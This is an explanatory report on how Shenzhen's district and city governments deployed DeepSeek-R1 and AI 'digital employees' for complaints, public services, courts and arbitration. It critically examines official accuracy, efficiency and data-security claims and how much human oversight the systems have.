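# DeepSeek and AI "digital employees" in Shenzhen's government

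## Longgang district installs DeepSeek on the government network

In February 2025, government offices in Shenzhen, a technology centre in southern China's Guangdong Province, began using DeepSeek-R1. This is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and analyse text on request. Longgang district installed it first, on 8 February. The city government offered it to every department on 16 February, and Futian district announced 70 AI "digital employees" the same month.

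Shenzhen has a city government and, below it, district governments with their own budgets. At each level, a Government Services and Data Administration Bureau ("data bureau") runs the digital side of the administration. The city's bureau (深圳市政务服务和数据管理局) coordinates plans, infrastructure and complaint handling across Shenzhen. Longgang's bureau (深圳市龙岗区政务服务和数据管理局) organises the building of the district's cloud and network, reviews its IT projects, manages its complaint channels and supervises data security. A subordinate body, the Longgang Big Data Centre (深圳市龙岗区大数据中心), runs the machine rooms. Because Longgang had its own machine rooms and technicians, it was able to install DeepSeek without waiting for the city.

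The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek powers Shenzhen government services* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Longgang installed the full version, which has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Smaller "distilled" versions need less hardware, but Shenzhen University, which runs the full version on Huawei's Ascend chips, reported significant improvements over the distilled one.

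R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, or weights. An office that uses a closed model has to send each request, along with any attached files, to the developer's servers. With R1, an office can run the model on computers it controls and send nothing out, which is known as local deployment. When reporters asked about data security, Li Xiaoming, an official in Futian's data bureau, ranked local deployment above R1's performance and low cost, according to *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* (2025), a newspaper article compiled from agency reports. The cost is low only in relative terms, because the weights alone take up about 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which calls for a set of specialised processors.

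Longgang put the model on its government extranet, a network separate from the public internet that Chinese departments use for non-secret work. Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, did the same that month. China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025) reports that the model there runs entirely inside the extranet, that staff use it through a small app, and that nothing is uploaded to the internet.

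A general model isn't trained on a district's own rules and forms, so engineers attach a knowledge base of policies, guides and past cases. The system retrieves passages that seem relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. Longhua, another Shenzhen district, has built a knowledge base for its public policy assistant. 黄, 那 and 徐 (2026), in *老百姓去办事 AI帮您把表单填好了*, report that it holds more than 3,700 standard questions and answers, which the data bureau collected from the departments. The district also compiled nearly 45,000 items of information about its procedures. Retrieval reduces hallucination, in which a model presents a made-up statement as fact, but does not eliminate it. The model can still misread a passage or make up an answer when the knowledge base doesn't contain one.

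R1 is now almost two years old, and no information turned up on which model version Longgang or Futian currently uses. Futian's March 2026 system is built around a local adaptation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). An agent plans and carries out a series of steps itself, but it needs a language model to do so.

### One base, five fields, forty applications

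Technicians finished the Longgang installation in the early hours of 8 February, and the model went live on the government network the same day. It was the first such deployment by a government body in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025), and it was open to every department in the district. Xi Wei, deputy head of the district's data bureau, said the aim was to create an efficient assistant for government work. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) says the system supports "over 20,000 civil servants", but this figure counts everyone who could use it and does not show how many did.

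Longgang already had many AI tools when R1 arrived. According to the Longgang District government's website, the data bureau released four batches of tools, 24 in total, built on other Chinese models between September and December 2024. Global Times put the total at 34 by 10 February 2025. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet that the Hong Kong legislature's secretariat (立法會秘書處) prepared for members about to visit Shenzhen, gives 40. None of these sources reconciles the counts. Whichever is correct, most of the applications that later reports mention alongside DeepSeek are older than R1, so it didn't contribute to any results they achieved in 2024.

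The fact sheet calls the system a "1+5+N" design. The "1" is a single model base, made entirely in China, which all departments share. The "5" refers to the fields of work it serves: running the city, services to residents, services to businesses, quick handling of public complaints, and office work. The "N" is the number of applications the district builds on top, which is open-ended. By February 2025 the base had a cluster of ten locally deployed models. The fact sheet does not name them, though R1 was presumably one. Because the base is shared, a department that wants a new tool does not have to buy and secure its own model, but a fault in a shared model can affect every application that uses it.

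Staff access all this through an office system, "Long Xiao i", whose 40 applications include a writing assistant for official documents and a tool that sends complaints to the right department. Longgang's list also includes several tools from November and December 2024 that search camera footage for lost property, vagrants or underage electric bicycle riders.

### How a complaint travels

No published account follows a single complaint through Longgang's whole system, but the route can be pieced together from descriptions of the separate tools. A resident files a complaint, say about rubbish in an alley. Complaints can come in through any of 152 channels, which now feed into a single procedure, according to the *Southern Metropolis Daily* reporter 颜 (2026), in *龙岗“AI实验场”*. The transfer tool reads the text and picks the department responsible, a step officials call dispatch. It is unclear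 from the public descriptions whether staff confirm each choice.

The department deals with the rubbish and writes back to the resident. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang District’s Fourth Batch of “AI+Government Service” Application Achievements Released* (2025) describes two further tools used at this stage. One finds and corrects grammatical errors in official documents. The other, "Civic Gauge", compares a reply with the original question and flags replies that are perfunctory or miss the point. This is sensible, since people often complain that bureaucracies don't answer their questions, but it tests only relevance, so a reply saying the alley is clean would pass whether or not anyone had cleaned it. Last, a "Bulletin Assistant" analyses what residents have submitted and turns it into a bulletin for officials.

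By 2026 Longgang was also running a version that detects problems without waiting for residents to complain. In *城中村治理用上AI“聪明脑” 龙岗依托城管AI大模型探索非标场景智慧管理*, 马 (2026) describes watching it spot a trader blocking a lane in Henggang, a subdistrict of 350,000 people. Fixed cameras, drones and cleaning robots supply the pictures. Software matches these against 50 standard types of problem, grades the case and sends a work order with the location to a nearby inspector's phone, all within a few minutes. A city-management model on the government cloud, again a local deployment, does the analysis. Neither 马 nor 彭 (2026), who covers the same pilot in *推动城市迈向“AI智治”新阶段*, identifies the model as DeepSeek.

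The district estimates that the pilot system reports more than 300 cases a day, that the average time to deal with a case has fallen by 33%, and that cleaning crews work about 30% more efficiently. The reform also included new standards and robots, so it is unknown how much the model contributed to these gains. There is also no figure for how many of the reported cases were real problems, and the case count does not show any time inspectors lost to false alarms.

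Longgang went further in 2026, when it launched "Long Xiao Er", an agent for running the city. Li Yuezheng, head of the district's data bureau, told 颜 that it can perceive, think, act and improve by itself. It draws on government records, video and online opinion, and it can send a robot dog to find street traders and ask them over a loudspeaker to move on. Using the dog this way leaves officials less room for judgment than they had in February 2025, when R1 gave them text and they decided what to do with it.

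### The assistant for businesses

Early in 2025, Longgang added a DeepSeek-powered assistant for companies to a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. Its successor, "Long Ai Qi", followed in September 2026 and gives each company its own agent with knowledge of government policy, which deals with departments and looks for business. In *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (颜, 2026), Huang Wei of the district's data company said that the government used to assign an official to a firm, but now the firm gets its own digital employee.

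The launch came with 100 billion tokens of free computing over three months. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each firm that signs up can have up to one billion, worth about 10,000 yuan by Huang's estimate, so the total would serve 100 firms at the full allowance. Longgang has some 30,000 industrial companies, and Huang wants every firm to have an agent, so most of them will have to pay or use far less.

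Longgang next plans to take people out of the first exchange between companies and government. 颜 (2026), in *龙岗建设省级AI实验区，两年后将落地千个智能应用标杆场景*, reports that in October 2026 the district, which had recently become a provincial test district for AI and robots, announced a project to connect company agents directly to government agents. A firm's request would go to a department and the result would come back automatically. The project has no results yet.

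### Can staff hand over data "boldly"?

Xi Wei told reporters in February 2025 that the greatest value of running the model locally is that government data does not leave the government's domain, so staff can "boldly" give it to the model to analyse and work faster.

The first half of that is sound. When the district uses a model on an outside company's servers, that company receives its drafts and residents' files, and may keep them in logs or use them as training data. If R1 runs on the extranet, DeepSeek need not receive them. This is a large gain for offices that handle residents' identity numbers and medical claims, and it explains why an open-weight model spread so quickly when commercial chatbots had been available for two years.

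But the argument addresses only the danger of disclosure to outsiders, and even there it has gaps. A question typed into a WeChat mini-program starts out on the public internet, in a private company's app. The district also does not own all its computing. The Longgang data bureau's 2026 budget includes a larger sum for renting AI computing power, and measures the district adopted in January 2025 list leasing among the ways to supply public services. The Big Data Centre planned to buy about 56 million yuan of contracted services in 2025, including almost 14 million yuan for data processing. Any claim that data stay inside depends on which models run on rented machines and what the contractors can see, and the budgets do not show this.

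Misuse by people inside the network is a separate risk. A clerk might ask the model to summarise everything on file about a neighbour. The request fails if the system checks the clerk's permissions before retrieving each document. Otherwise, the clerk can quickly search records that used to sit in separate departments, and the more data staff add, the more there is to find. Research for this report found no description of such checks in Longgang and no reports of misuse. The potential harm is growing because one of the October 2026 projects is an AI platform that the district's Communist Party organisation department will use to select and deploy officials, work that depends on personnel files.

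Local deployment does not affect whether DeepSeek's answers are right, because the same weights produce the same mistakes in a government machine room as on DeepSeek's servers. Zhan Jianfeng, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned in *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* that AI may make up content and cannot bear responsibility, so people have to check what it writes. Wu Shenkuo, of the Internet Society of China's research centre, told Shenzhen Daily that governments should guard against over-reliance. Xi's "boldly" is reasonable advice about what to put into the model but would be bad advice about using its output, and a tired official with many documents to clear may apply it to both.

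### What Longgang has measured

A search found no figures from Longgang for 2025 or 2026 on how often staff use Long Xiao i or DeepSeek, or how often the answers are right. *Longgang District’s third batch of AI-large-model-empowered governmental modules launched* (Longgang Media Convergence Group, 2024) gives the only accuracy figure found for an office tool, 95% for an assistant that extracts key information from contracts. It was published two months before DeepSeek released R1 and does not explain how the figure was measured.

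Longhua's data bureau has published such figures for its form-filling tool. It reports that the tool completes over 80% of the fields on an application, with an accuracy above 95%, and that more than 2,200 people and firms have benefited. These figures too come from an agency describing its own product, but outsiders can at least question them. Longgang's government has named frequency of use as a yardstick for its AI tools, so its data bureau probably has the counts.

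The bureau's budget for 2026 is 190 million yuan, 41% more than at the start of 2025. It includes 15 million yuan for the first phase of a project called "AI Longgang". The first phase covers the city-running agent, a command platform for robots, supporting software for the large models, a data platform and a security system. Chinese departments attach performance targets to such budget items, and the target for this one is to push construction forward. The target for another item, 2.8 million yuan for the district's map data, is for the Big Data Centre to reach at least 95% satisfaction among the departments that use the data.

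## City-wide services: the public chatbot, the hotline and the courts

On 10 February 2025, two days after Longgang's installation, the city's data bureau finished putting the full version of R1 on the government cloud, the servers Shenzhen's departments share. On 16 February it opened the model to every district and department, so offices could use R1 without their own machine rooms and engineers. The bureau had first tested the system's functions and security and simulated peak loads, when many clerks use it at once, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025), but such tests don't measure whether the model's answers are right.

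Official accounts differ on what Shenzhen was first to do. EyeShenzhen called it the first city in Guangdong to launch DeepSeek services for all its agencies. A month later, China Daily (2025) called it the first city in China to announce the use of DeepSeek in government services. The narrower claim is safer, because Global Times relayed reports on 10 February, before Shenzhen's launch, that departments in Guangzhou, Guangdong's capital, and in Suzhou, in eastern China, were using DeepSeek. Shenzhen may well have been the first city in the province to offer the model to its entire administration.

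### Shen Xiao i, the public assistant

On 22 February, the city added an assistant for the public, called "Shen Xiao i", to its services app, "i Shenzhen". The city handles more than 8,000 kinds of government business, and residents often couldn't find the right one or understand the rules. Shen Xiao i runs on DeepSeek and retrieves text from over 90,000 laws and policy documents, 680,000 question-and-answer pairs and nearly 10,000 guides.

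*从“人找服务”到“服务懂人” 超600万次答疑解惑背后，是一个7×24小时在线的“深小i* (樊, 2026) describes a resident named Yuan asking the chatbot how people in flexible employment pay social insurance. The chatbot gives the main point first, then the rules for different groups, the documents needed and a link to apply. Residents can complete eight common procedures inside the chat, including withdrawals from the housing fund. For ten harder ones, such as permits to dig up a road, the chatbot fills in about 80% of the form fields and checks the documents in advance. Officials now send back 40% fewer of these applications on average.

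In May 2025 the Hong Kong legislature's secretariat, 立法會秘書處, put the assistant's accuracy in tests at close to 90%, just short of the target of above 90% in the city's fourth "City + AI" task list. By June 2026 the city reported that the assistant answered over 95% of questions accurately at the first attempt. Neither figure comes with details of how many questions were asked, who wrote them, who marked the answers, or whether incomplete answers counted as wrong, so it is unclear whether the assistant improved or the test changed. A test drawn from the 680,000 stored pairs would be much easier than one made from residents' own messages, which often leave out a fact needed to apply the relevant rule. The totals for documents, pairs and guides are the same in both years, so it is also unclear how often the city updates them.

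An error rate of one in ten is high for a resident making an application, because one application raises several questions. If errors are independent, a resident who asks five questions has a 59% chance of getting five right answers at 90% accuracy, and a 77% chance at 95%. In practice errors probably cluster in unusual cases, so residents with simple questions do better than this and those with complicated work histories do worse. A wrong answer might lead to a wasted trip to a counter or a gap in medical insurance, and residents can't easily spot one because the model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

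No account describes an official checking the chatbot's answers before residents see them, and doing so would be hard when it replies instantly at all hours. Staff step in afterwards, when a resident asks for help. In May 2026 the city upgraded this service by connecting the app to staff in the districts and in busy departments such as social security and the police, and by adding video calls for problems that are hard to explain in writing. Staff respond a little over 100 times a day.

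That is a small number compared with the traffic. Shen Xiao i had 1.5 million registered users by June 2026 and had provided six million services since its launch, or about 12,000 a day. If all of these were questions and 95% of the answers were right, about 600 answers a day would be wrong. Some of the services surely weren't questions, but the gap suggests that most residents who get a wrong answer never reach a person, and many won't know that they need to.

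### The 12345 hotline

Residents can also phone 12345, the non-emergency line that the city opened in 2007. It was costly to run before large language models arrived. According to the city finance bureau's review, *深圳市政务服务数据管理局12345政府热线接听购买服务二期项目绩效评价报告*, each call cost 12.52 yuan in the year to June 2020, which was 5% or 26% more than in Guangzhou, depending on the period compared. The bureau found that callers were fairly satisfied but that staff efficiency was low. Much of the work is sorting complaints into more than 4,000 categories, which new staff take a long time to learn.

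AI models now help with most stages of a hotline call. When someone reports a broken street light, for example, software transcribes the call live and shows the operator relevant passages from the knowledge base. A model then writes a title and summary for the case and proposes the department responsible. The Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處) reported that operators respond over 60% faster with these tools, and that automated follow-up calls are more than four times as efficient as the staff calls they replace. The published accounts don't name the models, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek is one of them.

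The sources also disagree about whether a person checks the system's choices. Liao Xiaowen of China Telecom, which supplies hotline tools across Guangdong, told 潘 (2026), in *用数字温度守护民生 广东全面启动深化12345热线平台“即接即办”改革*, that dispatch is automatic and over 95% accurate. The commentator 马江博, in *大变局！铁饭碗迎来新挑战* (2026), wrote that the system only recommends a department and that a dispatcher has to approve each choice. His account is secondhand, and he attributes to Shenzhen alone 28 uses of AI that 潘 counts across several cities. But Liao also said that over 85% of the system's suggested categories are adopted, a figure that would make little sense unless someone could reject them. Staff most likely still confirm many cases, perhaps with a click.

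The 95% accuracy figure comes from the supplier, and no published test supports it. Futian reports only 82% accuracy for its own dispatch tool (刘, 2026, *民生类案调研一天办结 福田区43类AI数智员工赋能政务提质增效*). The platform that includes the hotline receives about 60,000 calls a day, according to 马江博. If the model sorted all of them with 95% accuracy, it would send about 3,000 a day to the wrong department unless a dispatcher caught the errors.

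New staff seem to gain the most. In a trial they dispatched 1.73 times as many cases as before, and the average time to dispatch a case fell by 52.8%. This gain is plausible because a suggestion saves newcomers from searching 4,000 categories. But newcomers who haven't learned the categories are also less able to spot a wrong suggestion, so their check on the system is weaker.

Another tool merges repeat complaints. It converts each complaint into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares new complaints with old ones. 潘 reports that this cut repeat complaints by 89%. Departments no longer have to process, for example, forty separate tickets about the same broken lift, but the figure doesn't measure whether the lift was repaired. The tool could also merge complaints about different leaks in two flats if the descriptions are similar.

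The platform also searches for problems that nobody has reported. It monitors 461 selected accounts and 42 online platforms, using 1,152 keywords, and opens a case when a post gives an exact address and a picture. This may get a pothole fixed sooner, but it also means that a resident's online complaint can become a government case even if the resident never asked for anything.

### The court's assistant

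Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court, which supervises the city's district courts, launched its AI assistant in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have been the assistant's original model. The assistant is easy to mistake for a DeepSeek product because EyeShenzhen mentioned it in the same article as the city-wide DeepSeek launch.

The assistant covers 85 steps in civil, administrative and criminal cases. It checks whether a new case meets the filing requirements, organises the file, prepares an outline for the hearing and points out discrepancies for the judge to resolve. The judge decides the outcome, and the assistant then drafts a judgment from that decision and the key facts the judge has confirmed. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen, a rising pioneer in AI* (2025), drafting used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes.

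By March 2025 the assistant had helped judges read the files of 170,000 cases and draft 160,000 documents. 立法會秘書處 reported that cases took 38 fewer days on average and that the appeal rate had fallen by 24%. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reported the court's later claim that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024.

Faster drafting probably saved some time, but these figures don't show how much of the change the system caused. They compare the court with its own past, and other things may have changed too. Simple debt cases close faster than construction disputes, so a different mix of cases would shorten the average. A rise in filings, or a fall in the number of judges, would raise the caseload per judge whether or not the court used AI. The appeal rate can drop because judgments improved, but also because more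 parties settled, and the system itself helps mediators settle disputes. The secretariat gives no starting average to compare with the 38 days, and it is unclear whether "24%" means a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Judges also had the assistant for half of 2024, so the rise in cases per judge doesn't compare a year without it to a year with it.

The court says dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system. If they start at different times, researchers could compare courts that already have it with similar courts that do not have it yet, which would provide much better evidence than Shenzhen's totals.

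On paper, the human check is stronger here than in the chatbot or the hotline, because a judge has to review, correct and decide at every stage. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, repeated in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported. But 744 cases a year is about three per working day, though judges have assistants to help. A judge with less time for each file will be more tempted to rely on the machine's summary. Li Bin, a lawyer quoted by Caixin, warned against this and wants judges to review the details of each case themselves. Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, an Oxford overview of AI in the justice system, describes training in these tools as neither mandatory nor systematic.

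In a city task list from autumn 2025, the court asked developers to extend its assistant with two agents. One would choose its own tools to carry out a judge's instructions, and the other would research difficult legal questions and help make rulings more uniform. The second would deal more directly with the substance of a judgment than the drafting tool does, and its mistakes would be harder to see than a wrong date in a draft.

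### Who pays for the next tools

The city's subsidies also predate R1. In December 2024 Shenzhen adopted measures to become an "AI pioneer city", which provide up to 50 million yuan a year for opening government tasks to AI firms. Departments describe the tasks, and the data bureau publishes them. If a firm develops a product for a task and the department uses it, the firm can apply for a subsidy. Under the city's 2025 grant guide, the limit for each product is 5 million, 3 million or 1 million yuan, depending on its score, and no applicant can receive more than 10 million in a year.

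Because the grant comes after the product is in use, the firm carries the risk of failure. Applicants have to submit performance and security tests by qualified outside bodies, along with a stamped report from the department on how well the product works and how satisfied its users are. These documents could settle many of the questions about accuracy, but the guide only requires public notice of the proposed grants and doesn't require anyone to publish the tests. It also excludes products that the government has already bought or built with public investment, so it may not cover the largest systems.

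By February 2025 the city had issued four "City + AI" lists covering nearly 200 uses. The fourth, which has 50 government tasks, sets the public assistant's 90% target but gives no accuracy figure for complaint dispatch. For a tool that drafts penalty decisions for street-level enforcement, the justice bureau asked for 70% accuracy in the first phase and at least 90% later. At 70%, an officer would have to correct three drafts in ten, and a missed error could leave a resident with an unjustified fine.

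The fifth list, from late 2025, adds another 50 government tasks, including software that drafts child-protection assessments. According to *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景 人机协同服务新形态将不断涌现* (樊, 2026), the city published 15 more in July 2026, the first of three batches planned for the year. One is a voice assistant that will answer routine questions in ordinary speech at any hour and pass complex ones to staff.

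China's national *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, encourage governments to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and prediction, but warn against hasty adoption and urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as those above them. Shenzhen's shared model on the government cloud fits that advice, but its task lists fit less well because they let each department commission its own tool from a different firm.

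## Futian's 70 digital employees: what they do and how well

Futian, the central district where Shenzhen's city government has its offices, put its departments' AI tools into a single system. On 15 February 2025 the district announced on WeChat that 70 "digital employees" running on the full version of R1 had started work, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). Each one is an account. Li Xiaoming, who coordinates the system at the district's data bureau, said 35 government units had them and that a department gets one or two, depending on its needs.

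An official who logs in finds a page of functions. They include daily and weekly digests of residents' complaints, a generator for labour-arbitration awards and a tool that prepares talking points for the foreign affairs office, according to *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革*. The district counts 240 of these functions, which it calls scenarios, and groups the digital employees into 11 types by kind of work, such as Party affairs, business services and services for disabled people. The number 70 is a poor measure of how much work the system does, because the same software could run with 35 shared accounts or 700 personal ones.

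Futian did most of the groundwork before R1 came out. In July 2023 it released a model for government work based on Pangu, a family of models from the Chinese company Huawei. During 2024 the district reviewed its departments' work for tasks that AI could help with. Gao Zeng, a deputy head of the data bureau, told 海峡都市报 (2025) that the 70 accounts resulted from this review, and that Futian used other Chinese models until it switched to DeepSeek in 2025. The district called its model "2.0" after adding DeepSeek, then in March 2026 used "2.0" again for a different product, a set of agents.

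### A work-injury award in four minutes

The best-documented task involves a labour-arbitration award. A man surnamed Hu broke his leg at work, disagreed about the compensation he was due, and applied to Futian's labour arbitration court, which settles disputes between workers and employers.

An official uploads the hearing record, the assessment of Hu's capacity for work and the decision that recognised his injury as work-related. The assistant, "Zheng Xiao Jin", looks up the relevant rules, such as those on what counts as an employment relationship, and extracts the key items for the award, including the amount of compensation. The official checks and corrects these items, sets the layout and generates the award with one click. The whole process took less than four minutes, according to a Xinhua report carried by Zhoushan Evening News (2025). Preparing an award by hand, which involved copying,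 pasting, looking things up and typing, often took more than four hours.

A sixtyfold gain is plausible for typing an award, since awards repeat a lot of standard wording, but less plausible for checking one. Nobody can properly read a hearing record and two official decisions in four minutes, so either the official already knew the file, and the four minutes leave out the time spent learning it, or the check covered little more than the figures on the screen. Compensation for a work injury in China depends on the worker's wage and the grade of disability, so if the system takes the wrong wage from the record, the award will look finished but the sum will be wrong.

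Guangzhou claims a smaller gain for the same kind of document. *将建50个政务智能体！广州“AI+政务”穗智政来了* (方, 2026) reports that an agent there cut the time to produce arbitration documents from one day to 30 minutes, which is about 16 times faster if a day means eight working hours. The Guangzhou figure may cover more of the work, but neither city explains when its timing starts and ends. An average over a year of Futian's cases, including those where the official had to rewrite the draft, would be more useful than the time for a single case.

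### "AI civil servants" and the iron rice bowl

The word "employee" alarmed people. Within days "AI civil servants" was a trending topic, and people were asking whether the digital employees would break the "iron rice bowl", the Chinese expression for a secure state job. 海峡都市报 asked DeepSeek the same question and printed its answer, which was that AI might replace repetitive work such as data entry and file review and reduce the number of low-skilled posts.

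A new recruit surnamed Lin, who had just passed the civil-service exam, told the Xinhua reporters about hearing that AI might replace some posts before having time to learn the job. Wang (2025), in *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, quotes a user of the social network Weibo who welcomed the efficiency but expected fiercer competition for government jobs, with serving officials trying to outperform their AI "colleagues".

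Gao replied that digital employees only assist, cannot make decisions alone, and hold no posts on the government's payroll. Li thought replacement was unlikely because the tools do repetitive, rule-based work, which frees people for work that needs judgment. When Hong Kong legislators visited in May 2025, the bureau's representatives compared AI to the car, which people who used to ride horses had to learn to drive.

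This doesn't answer Lin's worry about how many posts there would be, because a tool that never decides anything can still let three clerks do the work of four. The comparison with cars isn't very comforting either, because although riders learned to drive, grooms and farriers lost much of their trade.

The officials gave no figures on posts or hiring. In the visitors' report, Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處) recommended that Hong Kong study the functions and use of Shenzhen's digital employees, noting that its own government was cutting civil-service posts and that such tools could free up staff. Shenzhen's Intermediate Court told the same visitors that its AI assistant had not led to staff cuts, and that it used technology to cover the work of people it had been unable to hire. If Futian does the same, people like Lin will keep their jobs, but there will be fewer openings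 for those who have yet to take the exam.

### What the launch figures measure

The district's most quoted figure, an accuracy of over 95%, refers to correcting the format of official documents. A national standard sets the fonts, margins and headings of these documents, so software can check each element against a rule, which makes this one of the easier office tasks to automate. The figure doesn't measure whether the content is correct, such as whether a notice gives residents the right deadline. The "error rate below 5%" that usually appears next to the 95% seems to be the same result subtracted from 100. Futian also says that review takes 90% less time, but doesn't say whether this includes reading the document for its content.

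Chinese and English reports differ in how they describe the job that AI is said to have cut from five days to a few minutes. The Chinese reports call it "个性化定制生成", literally "personalised, customised generation". Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI ‘employees’* translates this as customisation, and Global Times as "personalized content generation". Wang's article, which attributes the figures to a district spokeswoman, Jin Yingzi, describes the job as producing a government circular.

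The size of the saving depends heavily on which version is right. If customisation means setting up a tool for one department, the district saves five days once per tool. If it means writing circulars, the district saves five days on every circular, which is hard to believe because much of that time would normally go on consulting other departments and getting approval. The Chinese phrase fits the first reading better, but it is vague enough to allow others.

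The remaining launch figures are mostly about speed. According to the district, one assistant writes scripts for safety drills 100 times faster, another makes screening companies for investment 30% more efficient, and a third makes assigning tasks across departments 80% more efficient. The district also says the third assistant raised the share of tasks that departments finish on time by 25%. This is the most interesting of the four claims because it concerns what happens after the text is written. As with the court's 24% fall in appeals, it is unclear whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. A tool that reminds departments of deadlines would probably help even without a language model.

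### Two hundred requests a day

Futian's early and later figures can be compared only for dispatch, and they don't match. At the launch, the district said AI had raised dispatch accuracy from 70% to 95%. The tool collected requests from the district's website, the 12345 hotline and other channels, and picked the responsible department in about a second. In June 2026, 刘 reported that the system dispatches 89% of requests, with 82% accuracy.

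Suppose 200 requests arrive in a day, roughly the number 刘 gives. The system dispatches 178 and leaves 22 to staff. If 82% of the 178 go to the right department, about 32 go to the wrong one. At the 95% accuracy claimed in 2025, about 9 would.

This assumes that the 82% applies to the requests the system dispatches. It could instead be the share of all 200 requests that reach the right department automatically. In that case, 164 of the 178 dispatched requests go to the right department and 14 to the wrong one, an accuracy of 92%, which is close to the earlier claim of 95%. The two years' measures may also differ in other ways. For example, the 95% may have come from stored complaints and the 82% from live ones. If the measures are the same and the 82% does apply to dispatched requests, either the tool got worse or it never reached 95% in daily use.

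刘 reports that before the district introduced the agents in 2026, four staff members dispatched these requests by hand, and only on working days. This is hard to reconcile with the 95% dispatch accuracy reported for 2025. Perhaps the earlier tool only made suggestions, or it served a different channel. 党 (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, reporting in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线* that the district has handled a million requests from residents in total. At 200 a day, this would have taken almost 14 years, so the 200 are probably only some of the requests the district receives each day.

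Even with 32 errors a day, the tool saves work. Staff would handle 54 requests instead of 200, with 22 to dispatch and 32 to redirect. But unless they check all 178 requests the tool dispatched, they find an error only when a department sends the request back, and the resident waits in the meantime.

党 reports that residents' satisfaction in follow-up calls rose from 48% to about 70%, while the share of cases handled on time reached 100%. The district's wider effort to deal with complaints quickly, which involves much more than AI, probably accounts for part of the rise. About three in ten residents are still dissatisfied even though every case meets its deadline, which suggests that slowness is no longer their main complaint.

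### A visit, but no audit

Web and news searches found no audit or academic evaluation of Futian's system, though such searches can miss journal articles. The closest thing to outside scrutiny was a visit by nine Hong Kong legislators on 26 May 2025. Their report repeats the performance figures the data bureau presented and includes no independent tests.

The legislators asked what the system cost. The bureau replied that it buys services on the market and rents servers, which avoids a large initial outlay and lets it change its order when a contract ends. It could not yet quantify the staff time involved because the work was still exploratory. The efficiency claims therefore don't account for the time people spend maintaining the knowledge base, giving feedback on the answers and learning to use the tools. In February 2025 Li said that the question he heard most each day was how to operate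 a digital employee. He took this as a sign that users were keen, and he may have been right, but answering those questions also takes time.

### The agents of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 Futian released "AI Digital Employee 2.0". Its agents take an instruction, split it into tasks and carry them out one after another. With the 2025 system, an official chose a function and got text back.

*Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) describes a digital employee at a service centre in Hetao, a technology zone on the border with Hong Kong. When a business applies to change its hygiene permit, the agent downloads seven documents, including identity papers and the permit itself. It checks them and writes a report with a recommended conclusion, and staff handle the rest of the application. This pre-check used to take up to a working day and now takes minutes.

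Another agent studies complaints. To find out why so many people complained about cosmetic clinics, for example, officials used to have to read thousands of cases, label them, compile statistics and trace the causes, which took between two weeks and a month. The agent does all this on a single command, compares how other big cities handle the problem and recommends improvements. Wei wrote in March that the result came "almost instantly". By June, 刘 reported three to four hours at best for a similar study of property management, and 党 gave one day for work that used to take about two weeks, with a human guardian reviewing the output. One day is more believable than "almost instantly" and still saves a lot of time.

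Accounts differ on how much the agents are based on OpenClaw. Fudan University says OpenClaw connects a language model to everyday communication tools so that it can carry out tasks such as replying to emails. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) reports that Futian's system is equipped with OpenClaw, and China Daily later called the system's core, "DinTal Claw", a localised version of OpenClaw. Wei, however, says the supplier developed the core architecture independently.

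A technical paper, *GenericAgent* (2026), makes Wei's version more likely. It comes from a laboratory that the supplier, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, shares with researchers at Fudan University. The paper describes an agent with a small set of basic tools and a long-term memory, much like the nine tools and the memory that the company advertises for Futian, and it treats OpenClaw as a separate system. If DinTal Claw is the government edition of this agent, it resembles OpenClaw more in purpose and nickname (both are called "lobster") than in code. But China Daily also quotes the company's chief scientist, Xiao Yanghua, calling Futian's agents the first "equipped with Open-Claw" in Chinese governance, so the matter isn't settled.

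In such an agent, according to the paper, software gives a language model the task and any relevant memories. The model either answers or calls for a tool, for example to open a file. A separate program runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The software then condenses what worked into a written procedure for next time. The language model can be swapped for another. The designers keep the tools few because each one takes up room in the model's input and makes a wrong choice more likely.

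The paper acknowledges that during long tasks, as material piles up, a model can lose track of constraints and invent facts, and that these errors compound in later steps. In the study of cosmetic clinics, if a model mislabelled refund disputes as injuries early on, it would produce wrong statistics, then identify the wrong cause, then recommend a solution to the wrong problem. The final report would still seem coherent, so an official would have to check a sample of the original complaints to catch the mistake, which takes some of the time the agent is supposed to save. The designers want the agent to remember only procedures that have proved successful, but if nobody notices an error, it may store a faulty procedure as a good one.

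### Forty-three types

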